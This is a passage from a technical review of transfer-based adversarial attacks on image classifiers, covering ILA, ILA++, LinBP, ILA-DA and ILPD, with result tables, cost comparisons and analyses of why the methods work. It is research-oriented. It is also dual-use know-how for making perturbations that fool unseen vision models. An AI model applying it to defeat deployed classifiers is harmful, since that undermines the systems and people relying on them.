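| FGSM | 63.6% | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| FGSM, refined at layer 6 | 42.6% | 44.6% | 55.5% |
| I-FGSM, no refinement | 44.4% | 45.8% | 58.6% |

So most of FGSM's 21-point gain seems to come from taking several steps instead of one. The best layer also depends on the baseline, since the rule gave layer 4 of the same network for I-FGSM. An attacker who changes the baseline therefore has to choose the layer again.

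### Baselines designed for transfer, on ImageNet

Huang and colleagues also refined TAP and DI²-FGSM, two attacks designed to transfer to other models, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The source model was Inception-v3, and the budget was 0.06, or about 15 brightness levels. They wrote their own implementation of TAP because its creators had not released code. The table again gives accuracy after attack.

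| Baseline | Inception-v4: alone | Inception-v4: refined | Inception-ResNet-v2: alone | Inception-ResNet-v2: refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 21.5% | 16.3% | 26.0% | 21.7% |
| DI²-FGSM | 50.2% | 26.7% | 54.6% | 29.3% |

These figures come from the third version of the paper. According to its footnotes, earlier versions contained results with incorrect normalisation (the rescaling of pixel values before an image enters the network). Figures that other papers copied from those versions may differ.

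Refinement gains 23.5 points on Inception-v4 with DI²-FGSM but only 5.2 with TAP. TAP without refinement still transfers better than DI²-FGSM with it, so the choice of baseline mattered more here than refinement. Refinement probably helps TAP less because TAP already rewards distance at the hidden layers.

In the ILA++ paper, Li and colleagues compared four baseline attacks under the same conditions, with ResNet-50 as the source model, ten ImageNet victim models and a perturbation budget of 0.03. They report success rates, so higher figures mean stronger attacks.

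| Baseline | Alone | With ILA | With ILA++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 25.25% | 56.45% | 60.42% |
| PGD | 29.01% | 57.64% | 60.79% |
| MI-FGSM | 34.85% | 54.36% | 57.54% |
| TAP | 42.88% | 62.93% | 64.21% |

MI-FGSM is second best on its own but last after refinement. It also beat I-FGSM on its own and fell behind it as a guide on CIFAR-10, where the networks were different, so the CIFAR-10 result is unlikely to be a quirk. TAP is best both before and after refinement, so a stronger baseline can also be a better guide. However, the regression in ILA++ adds only 1.3 points to ILA with a TAP guide, compared with 4.0 points with an I-FGSM guide.

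Li and colleagues interpret the MI-FGSM results to mean that momentum reduces overfitting to the source model, but that this benefit fades when the attack only supplies a guide. This would explain why MI-FGSM loses its advantage, but not why it ends up worse. One possible reason is that momentum keeps each pixel moving in the direction of earlier gradients, so the result after ten steps stays closer to a single FGSM step. This would fit the CIFAR-10 results, where FGSM made a much poorer guide than I-FGSM and MI-FGSM fell between them. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. Measuring the angles between the three guides at the same layer would be a way to start.

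### Ten steps or a hundred?

Varying the number of steps tests this dependence more cleanly, because only the length of the attack changes. Li and colleagues ran I-FGSM for up to 100 steps on CIFAR-100, with a budget of 0.03 and steps of 1/255. They used VGG-19 to attack a wide ResNet and vice versa, with 3,000 images that both networks classified correctly. At various points p along the run, they tested the I-FGSM image itself, then used it as the guide for ILA and tested the refined image.

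In these tests, plain I-FGSM kept improving with more steps, while ILA did best with a guide from around p = 10. A ten-step guide beat a 100-step guide in both directions of attack. ILA++ followed the same pattern when it recorded all the steps up to p, whether or not it normalised them.

The early steps overfit less, and Li and colleagues give another reason for stopping at ten steps that is specific to ILA++. The attack converges quickly, so the records from later steps are highly correlated and add little to the regression. Stopping at ten also reduces the regression's computation at least tenfold compared with recording 100 steps.

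The turning point might fall near ten steps because of the step size. A budget of 0.03 is 7.65 levels out of 255, so a pixel value that moves one level at a time in the same direction reaches the edge of the budget on the eighth step. Until then, I-FGSM mostly enlarges the perturbation. Afterwards it can mainly change which values go up and which go down, and those changes fit the perturbation to the source model. If this is right, halving the step size should move the best guide to about twenty steps, but if the number of gradient computations is what matters, the best guide should stay at ten.

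Ten steps have since become a convention. Li and colleagues used a ten-step I-FGSM guide for ILA in their 2023 paper on perturbation decay, citing prior work as the reason. The direct evidence for ten steps comes from two CIFAR-100 networks, and the best number may well differ with another step size or budget.

A comparison between papers suggests that the choice also matters on ImageNet. Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, ran I-FGSM for 300 steps on ResNet-50, until it stopped improving, and then applied 100 steps of ILA to the resulting images. The ILA++ paper used ten-step guides with the same source architecture and, it seems, the same hidden layer. The two papers share five victim architectures, and the averages for those five are:

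| Attack | LinBP paper, ε = 0.03 | ILA++ paper, ε = 0.03 | LinBP paper, ε = 0.05 | ILA++ paper, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 22.2% | 21.6% | 38.6% | 35.9% |
| ILA | 41.0% | 49.8% | 67.8% | 74.7% |

Plain I-FGSM does slightly better in the LinBP paper, but ILA does 7 to 9 points worse, probably because the baseline ran longer. The papers used different samples of images and may differ in other details, so this supports the CIFAR-100 finding but doesn't confirm it. At a budget of 0.1 the difference disappears, and both papers report about 93%.

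### LinBP as the baseline

LinBP, which Guo and colleagues introduced in that paper, changes how the attacker computes gradients. In an ordinary backward pass, the gradient can't pass through a ReLU unit that was inactive for the current image. LinBP lets it through in the later layers. For a block with weights W₁ and W₂, where M is the mask of active units, LinBP replaces the product W₁MW₂ in the gradient with W₁W₂.

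LinBP needs an adjustment for ResNet-50, where each block adds a correction to its own input and the gradient flows back through both the correction and the direct path. Removing the mask M increases the share that flows through the correction, but earlier work found that favouring the direct path helps transfer. LinBP therefore scales the correction's gradient back to the length it would have had with the mask in place.

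LinBP and ILA both treat the later part of the source model as more linear than it is, so combining them might add little. Guo and colleagues tested this by using LinBP's result as the guide for ILA. The table gives average success rates on the five ImageNet victim models.

| Attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 22.18% | 38.64% | 63.08% |
| I-FGSM, then ILA | 40.98% | 67.76% | 93.16% |
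| LinBP | 46.24% | 75.53% | 96.89% |
| LinBP, then ILA | 54.17% | 83.62% | 98.47% |

At the smallest budget, ILA adds 18.8 points to I-FGSM and 7.9 to LinBP. The benefits of ILA and LinBP therefore probably overlap somewhat, though a stronger baseline also leaves less room for improvement, especially at a budget of 0.1. Combining the two still beats using either alone at every budget. Unlike momentum, LinBP improves both the baseline's own transfer and the guide for ILA.

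The mask-swapping experiment on pairs of VGG-19 networks offers a reason. It showed that attacks fail to transfer partly because the networks differ in which later units are active. LinBP discards these activation masks in the backward pass, so the hidden-layer perturbation it produces should depend less on which units are active in the source model.

Guo and colleagues present LinBP as stronger than ILA, and it leads by 5.3 points at 0.03 in their results. The long baseline run may explain part of that lead. With ten-step guides, ILA averages 49.8% on the same five architectures in the ILA++ paper, which is above LinBP's 46.2%. At 0.05, ILA and LinBP are within a point of each other.

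### Repeating the baseline

The steps of one baseline run are similar, and the later ones are nearly identical, so in the 2022 regression paper Guo and colleagues tried running the baseline several times. PGD suits this because it starts each run from a different random point within the budget. Ten runs of ten steps give 100 recorded perturbations and losses, and the regression fits one guide to all of them.

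At ε = 8/255, ten PGD runs with SVR reached an average success rate of 66.14% on the ten ImageNet victims, compared with 64.01% for a single I-FGSM run with SVR. Success kept rising with the number of runs for both ridge regression and SVR, while ElasticNet gave unstable results.

Averaging probably explains the benefit. Suppose each run's guide is an equal mix of a part common to all runs and a part specific to that run, at right angles to each other. A single guide then lies 45 degrees from the common part. In the sum of ten guides, the common part is ten times as long, but the specific parts point in unrelated directions, so their sum is only about 3.2 times as long as one of them. The total lies about 18 degrees from the common part. But any bias that every run shares because of the source model is in the common part, so averaging can't remove it, which may be why ten runs gain only two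 points.

LinBP, a stronger baseline than I-FGSM, fooled the victims 52.74% of the time on its own at 8/255. Ten LinBP runs with ridge regression raised this to 72.16%, the best result in the paper at that budget. This gain of 19.4 points is smaller than the 35.9 points that ridge regression added to I-FGSM, which again fits the pattern of smaller gains on stronger baselines. With ElasticNet instead of ridge regression, the ten LinBP runs reached only 52.86%, almost the same as LinBP alone.

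These results are best quoted from the tables, because two of the figures in the paper's running text are wrong. For ten LinBP runs at budgets of 16/255, 8/255 and 4/255, the text gives 94.83%, 72.16% and 53.99%. The first and last figures come from a separate experiment with ℓ2 limits of 15 and 5, and the correct values are 93.94% and 34.99%. The mistake matters most at 4/255, where the single-run ILA++ result is 30.59%, so the true improvement is 4.4 points rather than 23.4.

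### What the baseline stage costs

The main computation in all these attacks is the gradient, which takes one backward pass through the source model per step. Guo and colleagues used 100 steps for the refinement stage and for the attacks without refinement. Adding ten steps for each baseline run gives the following totals per image.

| Attack | Gradient computations | Success rate, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
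| I-FGSM | 100 | 27.46% |
| LinBP | 100 | 52.74% |
| One I-FGSM run, then ILA | 110 | 60.02% |
| One I-FGSM run, then ridge (ILA++) | 110 | 63.38% |
| One I-FGSM run, then SVR | 110 | 64.01% |
| Ten PGD runs, then SVR | 200 | 66.14% |
| Ten LinBP runs, then ridge | 200 | 72.16% |

A single baseline run takes about 9% of the total gradient computations. Running it ten times instead of once adds 90 computations, which raises the total by 82%. With PGD, the extra runs improve the result by 2.1 points. The runs are independent, so the attacker can do them in parallel, but the refinement stage has to follow them.

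Pooling two baseline runs may work nearly as well as pooling ten. In the ILA++ paper, Li and colleagues pooled ten steps of I-FGSM with ten of PGD and reached 62.82% at ε = 0.03, compared with 60.42% and 60.79% for the two baselines separately. The gain of at least two points required ten extra gradient computations. Using a single TAP run instead of both reached 64.21% without increasing the number of steps. These figures come from a different sample of images than the table above, so only the size of the gains is comparable.

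A long baseline run is also a poor use of computation. The Carlini-Wagner test on CIFAR-10 used 500 steps for the guide and ten for refinement, and the result transferred worse than one from ten steps of I-FGSM. The 300-step guides in the LinBP paper used three quarters of the total computation and, if the comparison above is sound, weakened the attack.

Other ways of strengthening the baseline need no extra gradients. In their 2023 benchmark, Li and colleagues searched for the best combination of changes to I-FGSM that add little computation. The best one adds random noise to the image, drops random patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the image, and uses a variant of momentum. It computes one gradient per step, as I-FGSM does, and both ran for 100 steps. Averaged over ten source models, victim accuracy was 91.58% under I-FGSM and 42.42% under the improved attack. Adding ILA++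 lowered accuracy by 11.7 points for I-FGSM but by only 0.9 points for the improved attack, to 41.50%.

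## Does altering the image during refinement help?

The improved attack from the 2023 benchmark is strong largely because it randomly changes the image before computing each gradient. An attacker can also do this during refinement. *ILA-DA* (Yan, Cheung and Yeung, 2023) combined these random changes with two new ways of setting the guide. "DA" stands for data augmentation, the usual name for random changes to training images.

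### Why random changes reduce overfitting

*The Ultimate Combo* (2023) describes a general scheme for augmented attacks. At each step, the attacker makes m altered copies of the current adversarial image and computes the gradient from all of them. The perturbation then has to work on many versions of the image, as it does with the random resizing in DI²-FGSM.

Suppose the gradient at one pixel value is +0.3, +0.2, +0.3 and +0.2 on four copies of the image, while at another it is +0.9, −0.8, +0.7 and −0.9. On the first copy, the second pixel value has a gradient three times as large. Across all four copies, however, its average gradient is only −0.025, compared with +0.25 for the first. An attack that uses only the sign of the average still moves the second value by a full step, but the direction will probably flip with the next set of copies, while the first value keeps moving the same way.

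*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) treats the altered copies as an implicit ensemble, meaning that attacking several views of an image through one network resembles attacking several networks. A random transformation T followed by φ acts like the early layers of a slightly different source model. The resemblance is limited because every view still passes through the same weights.

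### Where the changes can enter

ILA uses three images: the clean image x, the baseline's image x_baseline and the image being refined, x′. Under the projection objective, the attacker maximises

d·v = φ(x′)·v − φ(x)·v.

The second term doesn't depend on x′, so it doesn't affect the gradient. The clean image matters only because it helps define the guide, v. Changing the clean image or the baseline's image therefore changes v, while changing x′ affects how the attacker computes the gradient.

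A transformation that moves the picture has to apply to all three images (the clean image, the baseline's image and x′), because units in many hidden layers respond to specific positions. Suppose a layer has four units that respond to four neighbouring parts of the image, and the baseline attack raised only the second, so the guide is v = (0, 3, 0, 0). If the attacker shifts only x′ one place to the right, the part that was under the second unit moves under the third, and following the old guide would change the wrong part of the picture. Shifting the clean image and the baseline's image in the same way gives the guide (0, 0, 3, 0), which matches the shifted x′.

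Yan (2022), in *Aug-ILA*, a master's thesis that preceded ILA-DA, accordingly applied random cropping and resizing to all the images that enter ILA. The objective becomes

[φ(T(x′)) − φ(T(x))] · [φ(T(x_baseline)) − φ(T(x))],

with a new T at each step. The attacker can no longer compute the guide once and keep it.

### Learning which transformations to use

In the 2023 benchmark, Li and colleagues found that adding more kinds of image change usually made an attack stronger. But adding pixel scaling to their best combination weakened the attack, raising victim accuracy from 42.42% to 43.12%, and mixing in other images as well raised it to 44.11%. They suggest this happened because the images no longer resembled anything the source model was trained on.

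ILA-DA tries to find suitable transformations automatically. Yan and colleagues sample each transformation from a probability distribution that they learn with a technique called Gumbel-softmax. Each candidate transformation i has a score sᵢ. An ordinary random choice would add noise gᵢ to each score and pick the highest total, but this gives no useful gradient, because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the winner the same. Gumbel-softmax instead gives every candidate a weight,

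wᵢ = exp((sᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp((sₖ + gₖ)/τ),

where τ controls how close the result is to a single choice. If three candidates have totals of 1.2, 1.6 and −0.3, their weights at τ = 1 are 0.37, 0.55 and 0.08. At τ = 0.1, the second gets 98% of the weight. The weights change smoothly with the scores, so gradient steps can adjust the scores as well as the pixels.

Learning the distribution again risks overfitting, because in a transfer attack the attacker can learn the scores only from models they can inspect, and the transformations that work best on the source model may not work best on other models. Learned sampling still beat random sampling in the paper's ablation, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes.

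### Reversing the clean image

The second technique, the reverse adversarial update, replaces the clean image with

2x − x_baseline.

This image reverses the sign of each of the baseline's pixel changes. If the baseline raised a pixel value from 100 to 108, the reversed image lowers it to 92. For small changes, the reversed image should make the source model more confident in the correct label. Using it takes one subtraction per pixel value, plus a forward pass that the clean image would have needed anyway.

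The new guide is φ(x + δ) − φ(x − δ), where δ denotes the baseline's pixel changes. If φ were linear, this would be exactly twice the old guide, and the change would have no effect because ILAP doesn't depend on the guide's length. Any benefit must therefore come from the nonlinearity of φ.

Suppose two hidden units change by 2t + t² and 2t − t² when the attacker adds t times the baseline's pixel changes to the clean image. The baseline's image has t = 1, so the units change by 3 and 1, and ILA's guide is (3, 1). The reversed image has t = −1, so they change by −1 and −3. Subtracting the reversed image's changes from the baseline's gives (4, 4), which weights both units equally. This is also the direction in which the units first change as t increases from 0, since both start out changing at a rate of 2.

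More generally, reversal cancels the second-order terms in φ's response, which brings the guide closer to the layer's initial response to the baseline's pixel changes. This would help transfer if that initial response is more similar across networks than its later curvature. This explanation is an inference from the formula, but it fits the finding that source and victim gradients become less similar during an attack.

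### Letting the guide follow the attack

ILA keeps its guide fixed throughout refinement. The third technique, attack interpolation, updates it by mixing the image being refined into the image that supplies the guide. Write x_g for the guide image, which starts as the baseline's image. The update is

x_g ← λx′ + (1 − λ)x_g,

where λ is between 0 and 1. The mixture always stays within the budget, because it lies between two images that do. It needs no gradient of its own.

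The value of λ determines how quickly the baseline's influence fades. If λ stayed at 0.1, the baseline's original image would make up 35% of the guide image after ten updates and about 0.5% after fifty. The rest would come from images produced during the refinement stage.

Updating the guide during the attack can reinforce whatever direction the attack already has. If x_g caught up with x′, and the attacker used the ordinary clean image as the reference, v would equal d. The attack would then reward the length of d in its current direction, which resembles TAP. The evidence on whether to update the guide is mixed. Long runs of I-FGSM made worse guides for ILA than ten-step runs did, which suggests keeping an early guide. But refined images transfer better than the baseline's, so they may also contain a better direction.

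### Results and cost

To attack models without special defences, Yan and colleagues ran 10 steps of I-FGSM followed by 50 of ILA-DA, with budgets of 8/255 and 13/255. Of the three techniques tested in the ablation, the transformations helped most, but the attack worked best with all three.

On ImageNet, *ILA-DA* reports an average success rate of 84.5% across nine undefended models, "19.5% better" than ILA and 4.7% better than the best earlier attack. If these are percentage points, ILA reached 65.0% and the best earlier attack 79.8%, so that attack had already closed about three quarters of the gap between ILA and ILA-DA. The abstract doesn't state the perturbation budget, but it is probably 8/255, because ILA's 65.0% is closer to the 60.0% that Guo and colleagues measured at that budget than to the 79.7% that the ILA++ paper gives at 0.05 (almost 13/255).

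The thesis reports even higher figures for Aug-ILA, which used ordinary random cropping and resizing. Its averages, also over nine undefended models, were 87.84% at 8/255 and 96.99% at 13/255. The two tests may have used different models, images and numbers of steps, so this doesn't show that random cropping beats learned transformations. But since two closely related attacks differ by 3.3 points, a lead of 4.7 points over other methods looks less secure.

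The paper also reports that ILA-DA beat existing attacks when tested against six defences, and that adding it to more advanced attacks brought further gains. These tests used a larger budget (16/255) and a much longer attack (500 steps) than the earlier tests, so they can't show how much harder the defended models were to fool.

A step of ILA-DA takes more computation than a step of ILA. Plain ILA needs one forward and one backward pass through φ for each refinement step. ILA-DA applies a new transformation each time, so the attacker also has to pass the guide image and the reversed clean image through φ. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a step goes from the equivalent of about three forward passes to five. Fifty such steps are equivalent to about 250 forward passes, compared with 300 for the 100 refinement steps that Guo and colleagues gave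 ILA. Learning the transformations could raise the total to about 450 if it requires a backward pass for all three images. Either way, the difference in computation is too small to be an obvious explanation for a 19.5-point gain.

### Refinement or augmentation?

The comparison with ILA changes the augmentation and keeps the hidden-layer push, so it measures how much augmentation improves refinement. Measuring how much refinement improves an attack that already uses augmentation would require a different baseline, I-FGSM with the same transformations and the same amount of computation but no guide.

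Li and colleagues ran similar controls on three other attacks: variance tuning (VT), IR and TAIG. Each attack averages gradients over several altered copies of the image at every step. VT, for example, adds random noise and runs 20 backward passes per step. The researchers gave simple baselines the same image changes and number of backward passes, and these baselines transferred better than the corresponding attacks. Li and colleagues conclude that augmentation and averaging may have been the most effective parts of these attacks, rather than the ideas their creators had emphasised.

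They did not test ILA-DA. The table compares their ILA++ results from the previous section with those under an ℓ2 limit. It shows the average accuracy of the victim models, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

| Limit on the perturbation | Optimisation | No refinement | ILA++ | Effect of ILA++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | I-FGSM | 91.58% | 79.85% | 11.7 points stronger |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Augmented | 42.42% | 41.50% | 0.9 points stronger |
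| ℓ2, 5 | I-FGSM | 92.61% | 89.08% | 3.5 points stronger |
| ℓ2, 5 | Augmented | 55.46% | 60.64% | 5.2 points weaker |

Augmentation alone strengthens the attack far more than refinement alone. Under the ℓ2 limit, adding refinement to the augmented attack weakens it. The original ILA also weakens it, leaving victim models with 59.67% accuracy. Both methods reduce transfer from eight of the ten source models and improve it only from EfficientNetV2-M and BEiT-B.

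The small average gain under the ℓ∞ limit similarly combines gains with some source models and losses with others. ILA++ improved the augmented attack by 0.9 to 4.4 points with VGG-19, Inception-v3, EfficientNetV2-M and MLP-Mixer as source models. The overall average of 41.50% implies that it weakened the attack by an average of about 0.7 points across the other six, which include all four vision transformers and ResNet-50, the usual source in tests of ILA++.

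Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, because Li and colleagues chose each method's settings on 500 separate images, using the same ten models that served as victims. A mismatch between the guide and the altered image is more plausible. If the guide came from unshifted images while the attack shifted and resized x′, refinement would often push the wrong units. Applying the same transformation to all the images would avoid this, so ILA-DA could do better than these results suggest. One could test this by adding ILA-DA's transformations to I-FGSM, matching the number of passes, and then restoring the guide.

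### Other combinations

An attacker can also use augmentation only to obtain the guide. *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients* (2022), which introduced TAIG, took ILA's guides from TAIG instead of I-FGSM. The paper ran the baseline for 20, 50 or 100 steps at budgets of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1, then ran 100 steps of ILA on ResNet-50. TAIG-R, a version of TAIG, gave the best results. In the 2023 benchmark, however, simple augmentation with the same number of backward passes beat TAIG as a standalone attack, so it might also supply a guide at least as good.

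TAP-style and ILA-style attacks can also randomly alter the image while computing hidden-layer gradients. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, TRAP, which starts from MI-FGSM and applies random geometric transformations as it computes gradients for an intermediate layer.

Random changes can also improve transfer when they are made to hidden features instead of the image. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (2024) adds random noise to hidden features and then runs MI-FGSM as usual, without a guide or a second stage. With ResNet-50 as the source model, this raised the average success rate on seven victim models from 55.57% to 61.64%. The gain was 1.9 points on DenseNet-121, which MI-FGSM alone fooled 88.5% of the time, and 7.8 points on a Swin transformer, which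 MI-FGSM alone fooled 26.5% of the time.

Even with augmentation, the attack's success evidently still depends a good deal on the source model. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Common Knowledge Learning for Generating Transferable Adversarial Examples*, trained a source network to imitate the outputs and input gradients of four networks with different architectures. On CIFAR-10, using this network as the source raised ILA-DA's success rate by more than 18% on average. When the source was a ResNet-18, the training also raised MI-FGSM's average success rate from 57.8% to 80.4%. They did not use vision transformers as sources for ILA-DA because the attacker must choose a layer in advance, a problem ILA-DA inherits from ILA.

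## Is a separate baseline attack needed?

ILA, ILA++ and ILA-DA all run a baseline attack and then refine its result. Li and colleagues argue in the perturbation-decay paper that this separation weakens the attack, because refinement doesn't keep to the direction the baseline attack supplied. Their replacement, intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD), has a single stage and no fixed guide.

### How refinement drifts from its guide

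Under the projection objective, a long perturbation that is not fully aligned with v can score higher than a shorter one exactly along v. Each pixel change also affects many hidden units, so some movement in other directions is hard to avoid.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of this drift on CIFAR-10, using their two VGG-19 networks with the same φ and a guide from ten steps of I-FGSM. Among hidden-layer perturbations with a similar projection onto v, those at a larger angle to v caused a lower loss on the victim. ILA's own perturbation had a cosine of about 0.90 with the guide (an angle of about 26 degrees), but a shorter perturbation directly along v did more damage.

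At that angle, a perturbation of length 10 moves 9 units along the guide and 4.4 units sideways. Suppose the victim's loss rises by 1 for each unit along the guide and falls by 0.8 for each unit sideways. ILA's perturbation then raises the loss by 5.5, while one that moves 6 units straight along the guide raises it by 6. ILAP still scores ILA's perturbation higher, at 9 against 6.

However, the straight perturbations in this test need not correspond to any image within the budget. Only v itself is certain to, because the I-FGSM image produces it in both networks, which share φ. If ILA beat I-FGSM on this victim, as it usually does, then the straight perturbation that beat ILA was probably longer than v, and there may be no image within the budget that produces it. The test shows that drift weakens the attack, but not that the attacker could have avoided it.

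### Shrinking the perturbation

Li and colleagues point out that a two-stage attack chooses v without checking how far the budget allows d to go in that direction. A guide can be very effective against c and still be impossible to enlarge, so the remedy of keeping v fixed and searching for an image with d = γv for some large γ may not work.

They therefore start from d, which some image within the budget does produce, and divide it by a number γ greater than 1. The shrunken perturbation d/γ plays the part of the guide. The attacker looks for the image whose shrunken perturbation does the most damage, by maximising

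L(c(φ(x) + d/γ), y).

The actual perturbation is then γ times as long as this guide and points the same way. Since d = φ(x′) − φ(x), the input to c is a mixture of altered and clean features:

φ(x) + d/γ = (1/γ)·φ(x′) + (1 − 1/γ)·φ(x).

With γ = 10, c receives one tenth of the altered features and nine tenths of the clean ones. This resembles mixup, a training method that blends pairs of examples, except that γ is not random. The attacker mixes the features only while computing gradients, and the victim receives x′ with the full perturbation.

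### An attack that must work at one tenth of its size

Suppose the hidden layer has a single unit whose value is 0 for the clean image, and the attacker can move it anywhere from −8 to 8 within the budget. The source model gives the correct label when the value is between −0.7 and 7 and a wrong label otherwise, so both −8 and 8 fool it.

With γ = 10, the inputs to c are −0.8 and 0.8 instead. Only −0.8 causes an error, so ILPD should choose the image at −8. This image is more than eleven times as far out as the source's lower boundary, and it would also fool a victim whose lower boundary is at −5. The image at 8 is only 14% past the source's upper boundary, so a victim with its upper boundary at 9 would still classify it correctly. An ordinary attack compares the losses at −8 and 8, and could choose either.

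ILPD tests c at −0.8 but never at −8. If c returned to the correct label below −6, the finished image would fail even on the source model. This can't happen if c computes the class scores linearly and the loss is the usual cross-entropy, because the slope of the loss then never falls along the line from φ(x) to φ(x) + d. If the shrunken perturbation raises the loss by 0.2, the full one, which is ten times as large, must raise it by at least 2.

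In practice c is nonlinear, so there is no such guarantee. A very large γ makes the problem worse, because the loss at the full distance is hard to predict from the loss at a hundredth of it. Li and colleagues therefore kept 1/γ between 0.1 and 0.5 in their main experiments.

### What γ does to the gradient

Write z for the mixture φ(x) + d/γ. When the attacker changes a pixel of x′, φ(x) stays the same, so z changes at 1/γ times the rate of φ(x′). By the chain rule, the gradient of the ILPD objective with respect to the pixels is

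(1/γ) · Jᵀ · g(z),

where J is again the matrix of rates at which the pixels of x′ change the hidden units, and g(z) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden layer, measured at z. The paper leaves out the factor 1/γ, which makes no difference because the attack uses only the gradient's sign.

I-FGSM follows the sign of Jᵀ · g(φ(x′)), so ILPD changes only the point at which the attacker measures the gradient of c. It moves this point back towards the clean image, where the gradients of source and victim agree better. If γ = 1, then z = φ(x′) and ILPD is the ordinary attack. As γ grows, z approaches φ(x), and the hidden-layer gradient approaches its value at the clean image. ILPD therefore covers the range between I-FGSM and the frozen gradient that, according to Li and colleagues, ILA approximates.

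ILPD's single stage doesn't save much computation. It avoids the ten baseline steps in a typical total of 110, but each of its steps runs through the whole source model, whereas ILAP's refinement steps stop at the chosen layer.

### Average results

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues attacked 13 victim models using ResNet-50 as the source model, 5,000 images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, they attacked seven victim models using VGG-19 as the source model, all 10,000 test images and a budget of 4/255. Every attack ran for 100 steps. The table gives average success rates.

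| Attack | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 22.36% | 48.62% |
| LinBP | 41.15% | 56.12% |
| NAA | 46.36% | 54.10% |
| DI²-FGSM | 46.88% | 53.48% |
| ILA++ | 46.99% | 58.94% |
| ILPD | 57.06% | 62.82% |

ILPD beats ILA++, the runner-up on both datasets, by 10.1 points on ImageNet and 3.9 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, DI²-FGSM comes within 0.1 points of ILA++ just by resizing and padding the image.

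ILPD and DI²-FGSM also work well together, with an average success rate of 63.23% on ImageNet, the highest in the paper. Against ConvNeXt-B, DI²-FGSM alone reached 29.76% and ILPD alone 44.54%, while the combination reached 53.42%. These results are more encouraging than those of the 2023 benchmark, in which ILA++ added almost nothing to an augmented attack. But that attack used much heavier augmentation than DI²-FGSM, so it was harder to improve.

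An appendix repeats the ImageNet test with four other source models. Li and colleagues fixed γ at 10 and always split the source model after its second block, but for ILA++ and NAA they reported the best result from any layer.

| Source model | ILA++ | NAA | ILPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 29.84% | 43.52% | 46.63% |
| DeiT-B | 23.66% | 35.35% | 44.28% |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 20.81% | 35.93% | 41.72% |
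| Swin-B | 13.23% | 21.41% | 36.77% |

ILPD came first with all four, although the choice of layer favoured its competitors. Careful tuning is therefore unlikely to explain its lead.

### The choice of γ and layer

Every γ above 1 that Li and colleagues tried worked better than γ = 1, the ordinary attack. The best value was 10 on ImageNet and about 3.3 on CIFAR-10. They suggest that an even larger γ might work better on ImageNet, but didn't pursue it. On CIFAR-10, the best setting lies between the ordinary attack and the frozen gradient, so measuring the gradient as close as possible to the clean image isn't always best.

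The choice of layer matters much less for ILPD than for ILA. Li and colleagues tried splitting ResNet-50 at different positions, from the stem (the layers before the first block) towards the output. The average success rate was above 53% at each of the first eleven positions, up to block 3-3 (the third block of the third stage). Splitting after the stem gave 53.12%, which beats every competitor in the main ImageNet comparison. ILPD also beat ILA++, NAA and LinBP at every position, with the widest margins at early layers. This helps an attacker who can't test different layers on the victim.

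The result at the stem also raises the question of how much ILPD needs a hidden layer. If φ were linear, mixing features would be the same as mixing images:

φ(x) + d/γ = φ(x + (x′ − x)/γ).

ILPD would then be I-FGSM with each gradient computed on an image whose pixel changes are scaled down to one tenth. ResNet-50's stem contains a ReLU and a pooling layer, so it isn't quite linear, but it is much closer to linear than the whole network. Splitting after the stem achieves 89% of ILPD's gain over I-FGSM, so much of the benefit may come from computing gradients near the clean image, wherever the attacker does the mixing. Running I-FGSM without a split, using gradients from the less altered image, would test this.

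### A possible contribution from noise

In the main experiments, Li and colleagues also added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to ILPD's clean image at every step. They did this to make the comparison fair, because the versions of ILA++ and NAA they used for comparison randomly alter the clean image while computing gradients. For a colour image of 224×224 pixels on the 0–1 scale, this noise has a typical ℓ2 length of 19.4, while the budget of 8/255 limits the adversarial change to a length of 12.2.

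The noise affects the gradients, though it doesn't appear in the finished image. With γ = 10, nine tenths of the features that c receives come from the noisy clean image. Testing different γ values doesn't separate this effect from the decay, because at γ = 1 the clean image has zero weight and both disappear. The paper's ablations vary only the layer and γ, so they don't show how well ILPD works without noise.

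A separate test weakly suggests that the noise may matter. On ten pairs of VGG-19 networks, ILPD beat I-FGSM by 4.00 points after 100 steps, compared with 12.3 points when VGG-19 attacked another VGG-19 in the main CIFAR-10 test. The paper mentions the noise only for the main experiments. But the test on ten pairs also used much smaller steps (ε/100 instead of 1/255), which alone could explain the difference.

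### Does ILPD solve the problem of drift?

Li and colleagues write that ILPD's perturbation "exactly follows" the direction of its guide. This is true by definition, because the guide is d/γ, a shrunken copy of d that points the same way. By that standard, I-FGSM doesn't drift either. The definition also doesn't keep the direction steady, because the guide turns whenever d turns. The useful part of the claim is that the shrunken perturbation has to be damaging by itself, which the objective does reward.

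ILPD's better results don't prove that drift limited ILA's results, because ILPD also updates its direction at every step and uses c and the correct label throughout the attack, whereas ILA uses them only to obtain the guide. Huang and colleagues, in their ILAF tests, and Guo and colleagues, in their regression tests, had earlier tried objectives that rewarded the angle and found little or no benefit. But neither set of tests reduced the drift while holding the length of d constant, so it is still unclear whether drift limited ILA.

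In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10, ILPD raised the victim's loss from ILA's 4.08 to 4.54 while producing a shorter d. This qualifies Li and colleagues' observation in the ILA++ paper that a larger disturbance in the middle layers generally leads to better transfer. A better direction can evidently make up for a shorter perturbation. The success rates are better evidence than the loss that ILPD is the stronger attack, because the victim would get a single image wrong at either loss. A cross-entropy loss of 4.08 means that it gives the correct class a probability of about 1.7%, and 4.54 means about 1.1%.

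### Later attacks, with and without a baseline run

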